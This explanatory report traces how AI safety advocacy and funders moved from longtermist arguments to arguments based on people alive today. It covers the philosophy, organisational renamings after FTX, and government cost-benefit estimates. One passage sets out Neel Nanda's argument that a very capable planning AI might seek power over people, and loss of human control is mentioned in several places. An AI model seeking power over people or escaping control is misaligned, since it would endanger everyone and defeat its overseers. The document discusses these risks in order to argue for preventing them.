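# The shift from longtermist to present-generation arguments for AI safety

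## What are the longtermist and present-generation cases for AI safety?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of the field concerns the danger that people will build systems more capable than themselves, lose control of them, and as a result die or lose the power to decide their own future. Some researchers study how to make such systems do what their designers intend, and others work on rules for the companies and states that build them.

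Supporters of AI safety work have given two main reasons for it. The longtermist reason is that an AI disaster could prevent all future people from existing, and there might be an enormous number of them. The present-generation reason is that the same disaster could kill the people alive today. The longtermist reason was better known until about 2022, but many funders, organisations and campaigners now lead with the present-generation one. Some have done so since the collapse that year of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded longtermist projects.

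Much of this debate took place inside effective altruism (EA), which *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes as a movement of people trying to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Some members focus on global poverty, some on animals and some on the long-term future.

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017. He later distinguished two versions in a comment on Alexander (2022), *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations is "a key moral priority of our time". Strong longtermism is the view that it is *the* key priority. MacAskill prefers to promote the weaker claim, partly because he is more confident in it and partly because he thinks the two usually imply the same actions.

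### The longtermist case

The longtermist argument took its modern form in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom observed that an advanced civilisation could use the energy of the stars to support vast numbers of happy people, so any delay in doing so means fewer good lives. He cautiously estimated the loss at more than ten trillion potential lives for each second of delay, assuming that people remain biological.

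Despite the cost of delay, Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of permanent failure should take priority over developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices can speed up or slow down the settling of space by a few decades at most, so whether humanity gets there matters far more than when. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom reckoned that cutting the risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to the EA Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, writers who now use his phrase usually mean the cost of extinction rather than the cost of delay. The forum is the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

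Applied to AI, the argument has these premises:

1. The future could contain vastly more people than the present does.
2. A life matters equally whenever it takes place.
3. Extra lives worth living make the world better, so it is a great loss if they never happen.
4. Advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.
5. Work done now can lower the chance of that, if only slightly.
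6. People should judge an action by its expected value, meaning the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together.

The conclusion is that even a tiny cut in the risk has enormous expected value.

The numbers do a lot of the work here. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, start with a modest future in which humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species might, with ten billion lives per century. That gives 100 trillion (10¹⁴) future lives. Their preferred estimate is ten billion times larger (10²⁴), because they give some weight to the possibility that people will settle space or that conscious minds will run on computers. They know that this invites the complaint that a few wild scenarios drive the result, so they also run the sums on the modest figure. For a cut in extinction risk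 of one millionth of one percentage point:

100,000,000,000,000 lives × 0.00000001 = 1,000,000 lives

A change in risk far too small to measure is therefore worth as much as saving a million people. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, values the same change at a hundred million lives, because he assumes that a billion people could live on Earth for a billion years.

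Greaves and MacAskill also estimate how much good spending on AI safety does. They suppose a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, which they regard as very conservative, and guess that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. On the modest estimate of the future, each $100 then does as much good as saving 100 lives. The same $100 spent on bednets against malaria, their benchmark for helping people now, saves 0.025 lives. They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence behind the AI figures, but the estimated benefit is 4,000 times that of bednets, so AI safety would still come out ahead even if the figures were much too high.

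The philosopher David Thorstad has disputed the first premise, that the expected number of future people is very large, though Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, finds a reply by Richard Chappell persuasive. Part of the difficulty is that a high, continuing risk of catastrophe shortens humanity's expected future. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. If the risk stayed that high in every later century, humanity could expect to last only about five more centuries, not ten thousand. A longtermist who thinks the present very dangerous therefore has to think that the danger will pass. Ord does, and compares humanity to a traveller on a narrow ledge, with almost no limit to what lies beyond it.

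The claim that lives matter equally at all times has wider appeal. Ord defends it by arguing that if lives lost 1% of their moral importance with each year's distance into the future, an older brother would matter more than a younger one with an equally long and happy life, which hardly anyone believes.

But someone can accept all that and still reject the claim about extra lives. The person-affecting view holds that an outcome can be better or worse only for people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, as Thornley explains in his *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, improving people's lives has value but creating extra happy people does not. Extinction would be terrible for its victims, but the trillions of people who would never come into being would lose nothing.

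Greaves and MacAskill have an answer to this that is specific to AI. Rather than leaving the universe empty, a system with the wrong goals, or a dictator who controls such a system, might fill the future with beings whose lives go badly, and might hold power for as long as civilisation lasts. Thornley writes that preventing large numbers of bad lives matters on all plausible moral views. However, in his 2003 discussion of the person-affecting view, Bostrom pointed out that almost anything we do now changes which people are later born, so our choices typically don't make any particular future person better or worse off. The longtermist reply works only if a miserable life counts against an outcome even when the alternative was a different person, or nobody. Many people would grant that, but it is an additional assumption.

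Expected-value reasoning is the step that most often makes newcomers uneasy. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, $1 billion buys a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the same money could help a great many people almost for certain. They consider the charge of fanaticism one of the most pressing objections to their view. They tentatively reply that refusing to pursue small chances of huge benefits also has implausible consequences, and that the chances here may not be small enough for the problem to arise. Ord shares their conclusion about priorities but is wary of this style of argument. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast about *The Precipice* (2020), he said of calculations involving 10³⁰ future people, "I personally always found it a bit like a trick."

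### A disaster that kills 99% and one that kills everyone

Existential risk is the risk of an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. The second half of the definition matters for AI because it covers a world in which everybody survives but a machine or a tyrant rules forever. It also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation.

Global catastrophic risk (GCR) is the risk of a worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity could recover from it. Ord mentions a threshold of deaths equal to 10% of the world's population, which the Black Death may have reached, while Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* counts only events that kill at least five billion people. A global catastrophe is not existential if humanity eventually recovers, even if that takes many thousands of years.

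The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the standard illustration, which Bostrom quotes. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. Parfit thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater.

With about eight billion people alive, a war that killed 99% of them would kill 7.9 billion and leave 80 million. Someone who counts only the living would see the loss of the last 1% as 80 million further deaths, which is horrific but adds little to the total. For a longtermist, those 80 million survivors are also the ancestors of everyone to come, provided that they can rebuild. The 99% war would be a global catastrophe, but a war that killed everyone would be an existential one, because it would also prevent the future generations that make up most of what longtermists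 fear losing.

A funder who uses the term "global catastrophic risk" can include disasters that a strict longtermist might rank well below extinction, without asking anyone to care about the far future.

### The present-generation case

Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following in the movement, put the other argument in deliberately inflammatory terms in 2022: for anyone under about 50, he wrote, "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know." ("Unaligned" here means pursuing goals that its makers did not intend.) Set out at the same length as the longtermist argument, it has only three premises:

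1. It is very bad for people now alive to die early or to lose control over their lives.
2. There is a real chance that AI will do this to them within their lifetimes.
3. Work done now can lower that chance at a reasonable cost.

The conclusion is that societies should put much more effort into AI safety for the sake of people already here.

The present-generation case doesn't depend on the size of the future, the moral weight of the unborn or the value of creating new lives, so someone who holds the person-affecting view can accept all of it. Alexander thought this was a great practical advantage because it moves the debate from whether anyone can foresee the effects of their actions in the year 30,000 to the question that matters most, whether there is a high chance that we will all die soon.

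Shulman and Thornley also see a political advantage in their argument from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which "assumes only that the present generation matters". They argue that a government that took the loss of future generations as seriously as the longtermist argument implies would have to impose extreme costs on its own citizens for tiny reductions in existential risk, and that voters would reject this.

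Present-generation arguments for AI safety count far fewer lives than longtermist ones, so they depend more on how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it might come. If Greaves and MacAskill's estimate counted only the eight billion people now alive instead of 100 trillion, $100 of AI safety spending would save about 0.008 lives, roughly a third of what the same amount spent on bednets saves. Raising the chance of catastrophe from their 0.1% to Ord's 10% increases the figure to 0.8 lives, some thirty times better than bednets, but only if the catastrophe would come while those eight billion are still living. The longtermist estimate would still favor AI safety over bednets if the probability were a hundred times too high, but the present-generation estimate would not.

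Leaving out future generations also reopens the question of how quickly to develop advanced technology, which Bostrom had settled for anyone who counts all possible lives equally. In the same 2003 paper, he considered the person-affecting view and estimated that extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. He thought this loss was very important but in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease, and so not the only thing that mattered. Advanced technology might also cure ageing, so a person who cares only about the living has to weigh the risk that they die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age while waiting for the technology.

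The two arguments are compatible. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that the most obvious reasons to care about existential risk "are rooted in the present", since almost any realistic catastrophe would be terrible for those who lived through it, but that the long-term future moved him most. *The Precipice* makes both arguments and also appeals to duties to past generations, the virtues of a prudent civilisation and the possibility that intelligent life exists nowhere else.

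### "Long-term" does not mean "far off"

Longtermism is concerned with effects in the distant future, but the dangers that cause them may be close, although many people have taken the name to mean a worry about distant dangers. Greaves and MacAskill start "the far future" at about a hundred years from the moment of decision, but they are interested in events that might happen well before then and have permanent effects. Most consequences of an action fade, but those of extinction would not, and those of rule by a superintelligent machine might not. A longtermist can therefore worry about something that may happen next year because its effects would last for millions of years.

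Alexander made the same point about biosecurity, where the typical project longtermist funders supported in 2022 aimed to stop pandemics in the next 10 to 30 years. The essay *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) lists "long term" among the misleading labels in disputes over AI, on the grounds that loss of control over AI systems might cause significant harm within a decade.

The present-generation argument, by contrast, depends on when the danger arrives. Estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed human abilities are called timelines, and they range from years ("short") to decades or more ("long"). Alexander relied on a forecast that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, which put the danger within most of his readers' lifetimes. If the forecast had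 pointed to 2200, longtermists would have had nearly as much reason to worry, but the argument from the deaths of people now living would not have applied, because none of them would still be alive.

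## Which organisations dropped longtermist language, and when?

Longtermism was at its most fashionable in 2022. MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, which argued for longtermism to general readers, and FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried set up the FTX Future Fund to pay for longtermist projects. By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, and Bankman-Fried planned to give away up to $1 billion by the end of the year. Recipients included a Cornell academic working on AI alignment and an organisation doing legal research on AI and biosecurity. Bankman-Fried told an interviewer, "There are trillions of people who have not yet been born." A political action committee he had founded also spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, who ran for Congress in Oregon on pandemic preparedness and economic growth and lost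 the Democratic primary.

Other funders used the same vocabulary. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity, launched a Longtermism Fund in August 2022. In *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, they offered it to donors "looking to support longtermist work". EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled individual donations, had run a Long-Term Future Fund since 2017.

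Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of AI safety, was then funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had a "longtermist" team and, until 2021, a "near-termist" portfolio, for work whose results people could hope to verify within their lifetimes. That year it promoted the leader of the near-termist work, Alexander Berger, to co-chief executive and renamed his portfolio Global Health and Wellbeing. The new name described what the grants were for, and the organisation thought "near-termism" gave the false impression that the work did not value future generations. The other team remained "longtermist", so the change was not an early retreat from longtermism. That team judged a grant by roughly how much it raised the probability of "a very long-lasting, positive future".

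### FTX's collapse and the lost grants

The Future Fund's staff resigned in an open letter on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022).

The Future Fund had existed for only nine months. According to a later Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), some recipients had never received their promised money, while others were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, and a jury convicted him in November 2023. A researcher with a grant from the fund might therefore have lost a promised salary or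 been living on money that belonged to fraud victims.

FTX had also funded other longtermist organisations. Earlier in 2022 the FTX Future Fund and Open Philanthropy had together given Longview more than $15 million, according to MIT Technology Review. But the Longtermism Fund kept its name for another year, and the Long-Term Future Fund kept its until it closed in 2026.

### The new names

The table lists the changes by date. The two from 2025 did not remove any longtermist wording, but they happened at the field's best-known funder.

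| Organisation | Old name | New name | Date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | "Near-termist" portfolio | Global Health and Wellbeing | 2021 | Describes the aims better; the old name implied indifference to future generations |
| Open Philanthropy | "Longtermist" portfolio | Global Catastrophic Risks | After 2021 | None given |
| Open Philanthropy | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | By November 2023 | None given officially |
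| Giving What We Can | "Creating a better future" | "Reducing global catastrophic risks" | By November 2023 | Covers donors with different motives; fits the causes and organisations it recommends |
| Longview Philanthropy | Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund | November 2023 | None given for the name itself |
| Open Philanthropy | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Navigating Transformative AI | October 2025 | Covers AI's benefits too; corrects the impression that the funder opposed AI |
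| Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | November 2025 | Now works with many donors; people confused it with other bodies |
| EA Funds | Long-Term Future Fund (closed) | Transformative AI Fund (a new fund) | August 2026 | Old managers left; the new team should earn its own reputation |

Most of the organisations that removed longtermist language did so in 2023. That November, Barnes (2023) listed several examples in an EA Forum post, *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, and guessed that worries about public relations explained almost all of them. He found it disorienting that people had promoted longtermism so loudly around the launch of MacAskill's book and were now "essentially disowning the word", with little acknowledgement of the change. Staff at two of the organisations replied that public relations was not the main reason.

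Claire Zabel worked at Open Philanthropy, which had just renamed the team that funded field-building (recruiting and training people to work on a problem, and creating the institutions that employ them). On its page *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, Open Philanthropy gave the team's old name but no reason for the change. Zabel personally thought that people doing this outreach often cared mainly about catastrophic risks, or AI in particular, but had inherited vocabulary that emphasised something else. She had shared a draft of this argument in the summer of 2022, before FTX collapsed, and shorter timelines had since strengthened her preference for "GCR". She still considered "longtermism" a useful word for the idea it names, and objected only to people using it too broadly.

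Open Philanthropy also renamed its longtermist portfolio and changed the test for grants. According to its *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios*, staff now asked roughly how much a grant reduced the chance of an event that "endangers billions of people". The old and new tests will often favour the same projects, but not always. Preventing a pandemic that would have killed four billion people does very well on the new test, but perhaps poorly on the old one if the world would have recovered anyway. Research on how people should share power once advanced AI has arrived safely might do poorly on the new test and well on the old one. Of the changes in wording made around 2023, this one could most easily have led to different grants.

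Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, replied to Barnes on the charity's behalf. The charity had replaced a cause area called "creating a better future" with "reducing global catastrophic risks", and he wrote that the change "really was not based on PR". He said a cause area should suit donors with different values, whether they give to protect future generations or to help people alive today, and he wanted a name that included both. The charity would still recommend projects that made sense only to a longtermist.

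The charity's website only partly reflected that idea. Giving What We Can renamed its page "Safeguarding the long-term future" to *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, explaining that the new title better fit the causes and organisations it now recommended. But it still argued there that these risks affect "everyone who could ever live", and it warned that readers who care less about future people might be less interested in this work. The page offered little to persuade people who worry only about the living, whom Townsend hoped to include.

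The Longtermism Fund was renamed when Longview took control of it. Giving What We Can had started the fund, asked Longview to choose the grants and written the publicity. By 2023 it was also trying to judge whether donors should use the fund, and it resolved this conflict of interest by handing over the fund entirely. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, told donors that the transition and renaming did "not represent a material change to the fund's grantmaking". Townsend also told Barnes that "brand association" was not why Giving What We Can stepped back. The conflict of interest explains that decision, but not why Longview chose a name without "longtermism" in it.

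The description of the fund changed more slowly than its name. For a while Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* still described the fund's grantees as organisations "working to safeguard the long-term future of humanity". Giving What We Can later wrote of "global security risks from emerging technologies" instead. In its 2024 appeal to donors, Longview Philanthropy presented the fund as a response to the next decade's threats to global security, including AI-assisted cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and a new nuclear arms race, and mentioned the old name only in a note near the end. More than half of that year's money went to civil society organisations helping to draft a code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. Longview also paid for unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese.

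The new name does not explain all of this. Longview and Giving What We Can designed the fund from the start for work that a wide range of donors could understand, even when "longtermism" was in the title.

### Two changes in 2025 that were about something else

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, renamed its AI programme on 15 October 2025. In its *AI Program Update* (2025), the organisation said some people had taken its focus on the dangers of AI as opposition to AI, or to technology in general. It also wanted room to fund work on obtaining AI's benefits. It said the vast majority of the money would still go towards preventing catastrophes, and no area of grantmaking would end.

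The announcement gave three reasons for concentrating on catastrophes. Markets neglect safety because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, competition pushes companies to spend too little on it, and governments and civil society have responded slowly to progress in AI. None of these depends on how many people will live in the future. However, "Navigating Transformative AI" covers more of what longtermists care about than "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" did. Barnes complained that the language of catastrophic risk ignores the difference between a merely acceptable future and an excellent one, and the new programme could fund work on that difference.

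A month later the whole organisation became Coefficient Giving. It had begun almost as an outsourced staff for Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. By 2025 it was also raising money from others, but many outsiders still thought of it as the couple's own foundation. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a philanthropy research centre, that it directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explained that the "Open" in Open Philanthropy had partly referred to unusual transparency, such as publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, which the staff had found hard to sustain as the organisation grew. The old name had also led journalists to arrive at meetings believing that the organisation was part of OpenAI, and some potential grantees to confuse it with the Open Society Foundations.

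Longtermism was not part of this explanation, and on the EA Forum Coefficient Giving answered "Nope" when asked whether its relationship with effective altruism had changed. The reorganisation split the Capacity Building team's work between the AI fund and a new Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, so the team no longer had its own fund, though it kept its members and structure. The team had dropped "Effective Altruism" and "Longtermism" from its title about two years earlier.

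### The public funds close in 2026

Small donors could give to the Long-Term Future Fund until August 2026, when its managers decided to leave and close it. By then it had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, many of them to individuals or very new projects.

In the closing announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of the departing managers explained that AI safety had few other funders in 2017 and now has many, and that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Some of the grants that manager most wanted to make also created legal or reputational difficulties for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. The announcement did not give the fund's name or philosophy as a reason for closing. The new team did not inherit the name because the fund's reputation rested on particular people's judgement, and the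 new team would have to earn its own reputation.

The difference in scope between the two funds appears only in a footnote. The old fund's remit was "broadly longtermist", but in practice it had come to focus mostly on AI before the name changed. EA Funds set up its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, mainly for technical safety research and AI governance. The new fund will support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only where AI is involved. A small minority of its grants may go to questions such as whether AI systems can have experiences, or how to make the future go very well.

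The Emerging Challenges Fund is closing as well, after raising money from more than 2,000 donors and granting over $3.5 million. In *Emerging Challenges Fund*, Longview Philanthropy explained that running a public fund across several causes takes sustained attention, and that its own strength lies in advising major donors. Since 2023, Giving What We Can had passed its donors' money for catastrophic risks to the two closing funds. According to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), it approached eight possible replacements for evaluation, and only Longview's nuclear weapons fund was ready. The Emerging Challenges Fund had dropped longtermism from its name three years before closing, while the other fund was named for the long-term future.

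### The Oxford institutes

Oxford University housed two research centres closely associated with longtermism, and both have closed. Nick Bostrom founded one of them, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), in 2005, and its researchers helped develop the ideas of existential risk, AI alignment and longtermism. In its own history, FHI blamed its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

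The Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* (2024) quoted Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), who wrote of "a gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy". The institute's final report was a little more self-critical, and compared FHI to a colourful fish that had outgrown its hole in the reef and upset the neighbours. The university called the closure a "difficult decision" and praised the institute's contribution. The forum post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down* dismissed the university's response as a "non-statement".

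These accounts come mostly from one side of the quarrel, but the dates show that the institute's troubles did not start with the FTX scandal. The freeze began two years before FTX collapsed, when longtermism was still gaining money and attention. Oxford made its final decision a year after the collapse, and the published explanations don't establish whether the scandal made that decision easier.

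The Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good, opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. It gave no reason in its closing statement, so its closure is poor evidence for any theory about longtermism's decline. The Forethought Foundation, which MacAskill founded in 2018 partly to support research on longtermism, closed in 2024, according to the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*. He has since co-founded a separate organisation, Forethought Research.

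### Who kept the word

Academic philosophers kept the term "longtermism". In 2025, the year the Global Priorities Institute closed, Oxford University Press published *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. The book includes Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism, but also Shulman and Thornley's chapter on longtermism's "limited role" in government policy and a chapter arguing that, on standard population models, reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective. Thorstad is one of the view's main critics. Philosophers use the word to name a thesis that people can defend or attack, so an embarrassing association gives them little reason to change it.

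Some organisations kept longtermist ideas but stopped using the word. In 2026 Giving What We Can's website menu still listed "Existential Risk" with the description "Protect future generations". People on the EA Forum still debated longtermism by name, as in the post *Why haven’t we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?*, which appeared eight years after MacAskill proposed the term. In 2023 one commenter on Barnes's list doubted that a shift was under way, noting that the Long-Term Future Fund was still running while a fund for global health had closed. That was a fair objection then, but the Long-Term Future Fund has since closed too.

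Good counts of how often people use the word "longtermism" are hard to find. The *Longtermism* page on Exploding Topics, a commercial tracker of internet searches, gives a search volume of 2,900 and marks interest as "peaked". The tracker first picked up the term on 25 November 2022, two weeks after FTX went bankrupt, so some of the searches probably came from people reading about the scandal, and they are weak evidence of how AI safety advocates talk. One commenter's impression from inside the movement is also weak evidence that interest has declined. Replying to the forum question *In the last 2 years, what surprising ideas has EA championed* (2024), the commenter judged that *What We Owe the Future* captured the movement's mood much less well than *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays on the rapid approach of superhuman AI. The commenter had also noticed people deleting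 "effective altruism" from their LinkedIn profiles and taking meetings in Washington.

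## Does the case for AI safety hold if only people alive today count?

Neel Nanda, a researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, complained in 2022 that effective altruists were giving newcomers too much moral philosophy. He thought two factual claims were enough: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that biological threats such as engineered pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. In his view, anyone who believes either claim has reason to work on that problem under most reasonable moral views. Nanda himself doubted that we should maximise total happiness, had some sympathy for the person-affecting view and cared much less about people in the distant future than about people now. He still worked full-time on preventing extinction by AI, and he saw no important way in which his moral views changed what he should do.

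Nanda argued briefly for the 1% figure. Evolution produced human intelligence despite tight limits on how much energy a brain can use and how large a head can pass through the birth canal, so engineers may well do better. People would then share the world with something more intelligent than themselves, as gorillas do now, and gorillas survive mostly because humans let them. A very capable machine that makes plans and understands how power works might try to gain power over people, since power helps with almost any goal. Nanda himself put the chance of extinction at 10–20%. He asked readers only to agree that a small chance of disaster can justify a lot of work, as it does for people who design bridges and aircraft, not to accept expected-value reasoning in full.

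After warning readers that AI might kill them and everyone they know, Alexander asked in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* whether a longtermist and a thoughtful short-termist would ever act differently. He decided that they rarely would. He constructed an exception in which one option certainly lifts a billion people out of poverty and the other has a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for someone who counts only people alive today, while a longtermist greatly prefers to prevent the war. But nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty, and Alexander admitted that he had included that assumption to make the numbers work.

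Nanda thought a 1% chance of ending humanity was enough to justify working on a problem that fewer than 500 people were working on. A critic replied that a serious danger justifies work only if there is a plan that reduces it, and that many people in the field doubt that most AI safety research does. Some fear that careless work increases the danger.

How much it is worth paying for a plan that works depends on who is paying. American regulators value preventing one American death at $7 million or more. A donor can prevent a death for about $4,500 by giving to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives in poor countries. A programme that costs $1 million per life saved is therefore a bargain for the US government but far too expensive for the donor.

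### What a government should pay

Shulman and Thornley ask what the United States would do about catastrophes if it followed the rule it already applies to road safety and pollution. Agencies estimate how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is the value of a statistical life (VSL). For 2021, the Department of Transportation's main VSL figure was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

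The two authors propose a package of measures for the coming decade. It includes vaccine prototypes, protective equipment, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They judge that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe, which for them means at least five billion deaths, by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The world will have fewer than nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such an event is at least five in nine, and the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points:

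330,000,000 Americans × 0.00055 = 181,500 lives

181,500 lives × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

They assume that the government pays at the start and sees the benefit only at the end of the decade, so they discount the benefit at 7% a year, the highest rate that US regulators use:

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The package would cost less than $400 billion. About 80% of the years of life it saves would go to Americans who are already alive, and those years alone are worth about $517 billion. The package would therefore be worth its cost even to an American government that ignored foreigners and everyone born after 2025.

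Most of these inputs are cautious. With the main VSL, a 3% discount rate and the 0.5-point cut in risk that Shulman and Thornley think most likely, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. But if the government values a year of healthy life at $100,000, as some health economists would, a 0.1-point cut is worth about $412 billion, only slightly more than the package costs.

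The claim that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a very large set of worlds like ours in 2025, differing only in what we are unsure about. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, which they call a low bar. Combining Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war), they get a total risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. This gives an average American about a 1% chance of dying in one of these disasters within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The package would have to remove only about a twentieth of the total risk. That makes the claim plausible, but it isn't evidence that any particular measure works.

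AI safety and governance also get little of the money, at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in Shulman and Thornley's itemised estimate, or about 3%. Nearly $300 billion goes to pandemics, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures. The pandemic measures have the firmest support, since the cost of Covid-19 alone can justify them, without any forecast of an unprecedented event. So the headline result mostly shows that the United States should prepare for pandemics.

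AI safety spending still looks worthwhile when considered on its own. On the same cautious assumptions, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is worth $646 billion, so spending $10 billion on AI safety is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 65,000. It is hard to be confident that a serious research programme would achieve less than that, unless one thinks the danger is imaginary or the research is useless or harmful.

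In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk falls within a decade, spreading that amount over the decade comes to more than 10% of GDP a year, before accounting for how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

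Jones then builds a model in which a selfish population chooses how much to spend on AI safety, and runs it ten million times with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effect of spending. The best amount averages 8.1% of GDP a year. It is at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the average rises to 18.4%.

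These averages look too high, because the model's central example fails a cost-benefit test. In that example, the risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. The recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. At Jones's figure of $85,000 of GDP per person, each American would pay about $134,000 over the decade. Each person's chance of death would fall by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to compare the benefits of ten years of spending with the cost of only one year. With all ten years' costs included, the best amount to spend in this example is zero.

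AI safety could still be worth funding despite that result. In the central example, Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP, about $28 trillion, would remove only half of the removable risk. Shulman and Thornley expect less than 2% of that sum to cut risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. If they are roughly right, the selfish case for spending is strong, but it supports tens of billions of dollars a year rather than trillions.

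*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) takes its title from the slang term for a person's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. It finds that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, indefinitely, to avoid that risk, even on the very low estimates associated with the AI scientist Yann LeCun. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year, so a person's welfare a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as it does today. This gives future generations far less weight than longtermism does, but more than a strict present-generation view would.

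The case for government spending can also hold for people who doubt that the danger is large. In 2022, more than 200 people took part in a four-month forecasting tournament on existential risk. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and specialists put it at 3%. A calculation in *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* suggests that even forecasts this low would justify high spending, provided that someone can find effective measures that are cheap enough.

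Shulman and Thornley explain why governments haven't taken measures that would be in their citizens' own interest. Almost everyone would benefit from a safer world, but almost nobody gains by working for one, because each campaigner bears a large share of the burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit. Politicians also have weak incentives to act. Shulman and Thornley see a role for longtermists, who are willing to do the unrewarded work of persuading governments to protect their own citizens.

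### Whether longtermism asks too much

Cost-benefit analysis also limits how much a government should do to prevent catastrophe, and Shulman and Thornley think the best-known longtermist argument does not. They say it "overshoots" and could place large burdens on people alive today. A government that followed it could pay researchers high salaries not to work on technologies that carry even very small risks. It could build underground colonies whose residents never meet the rest of humanity and spend their lives training to rebuild civilisation. It would fund this by raising taxes on consumption and cutting Social Security, medical care and parks.

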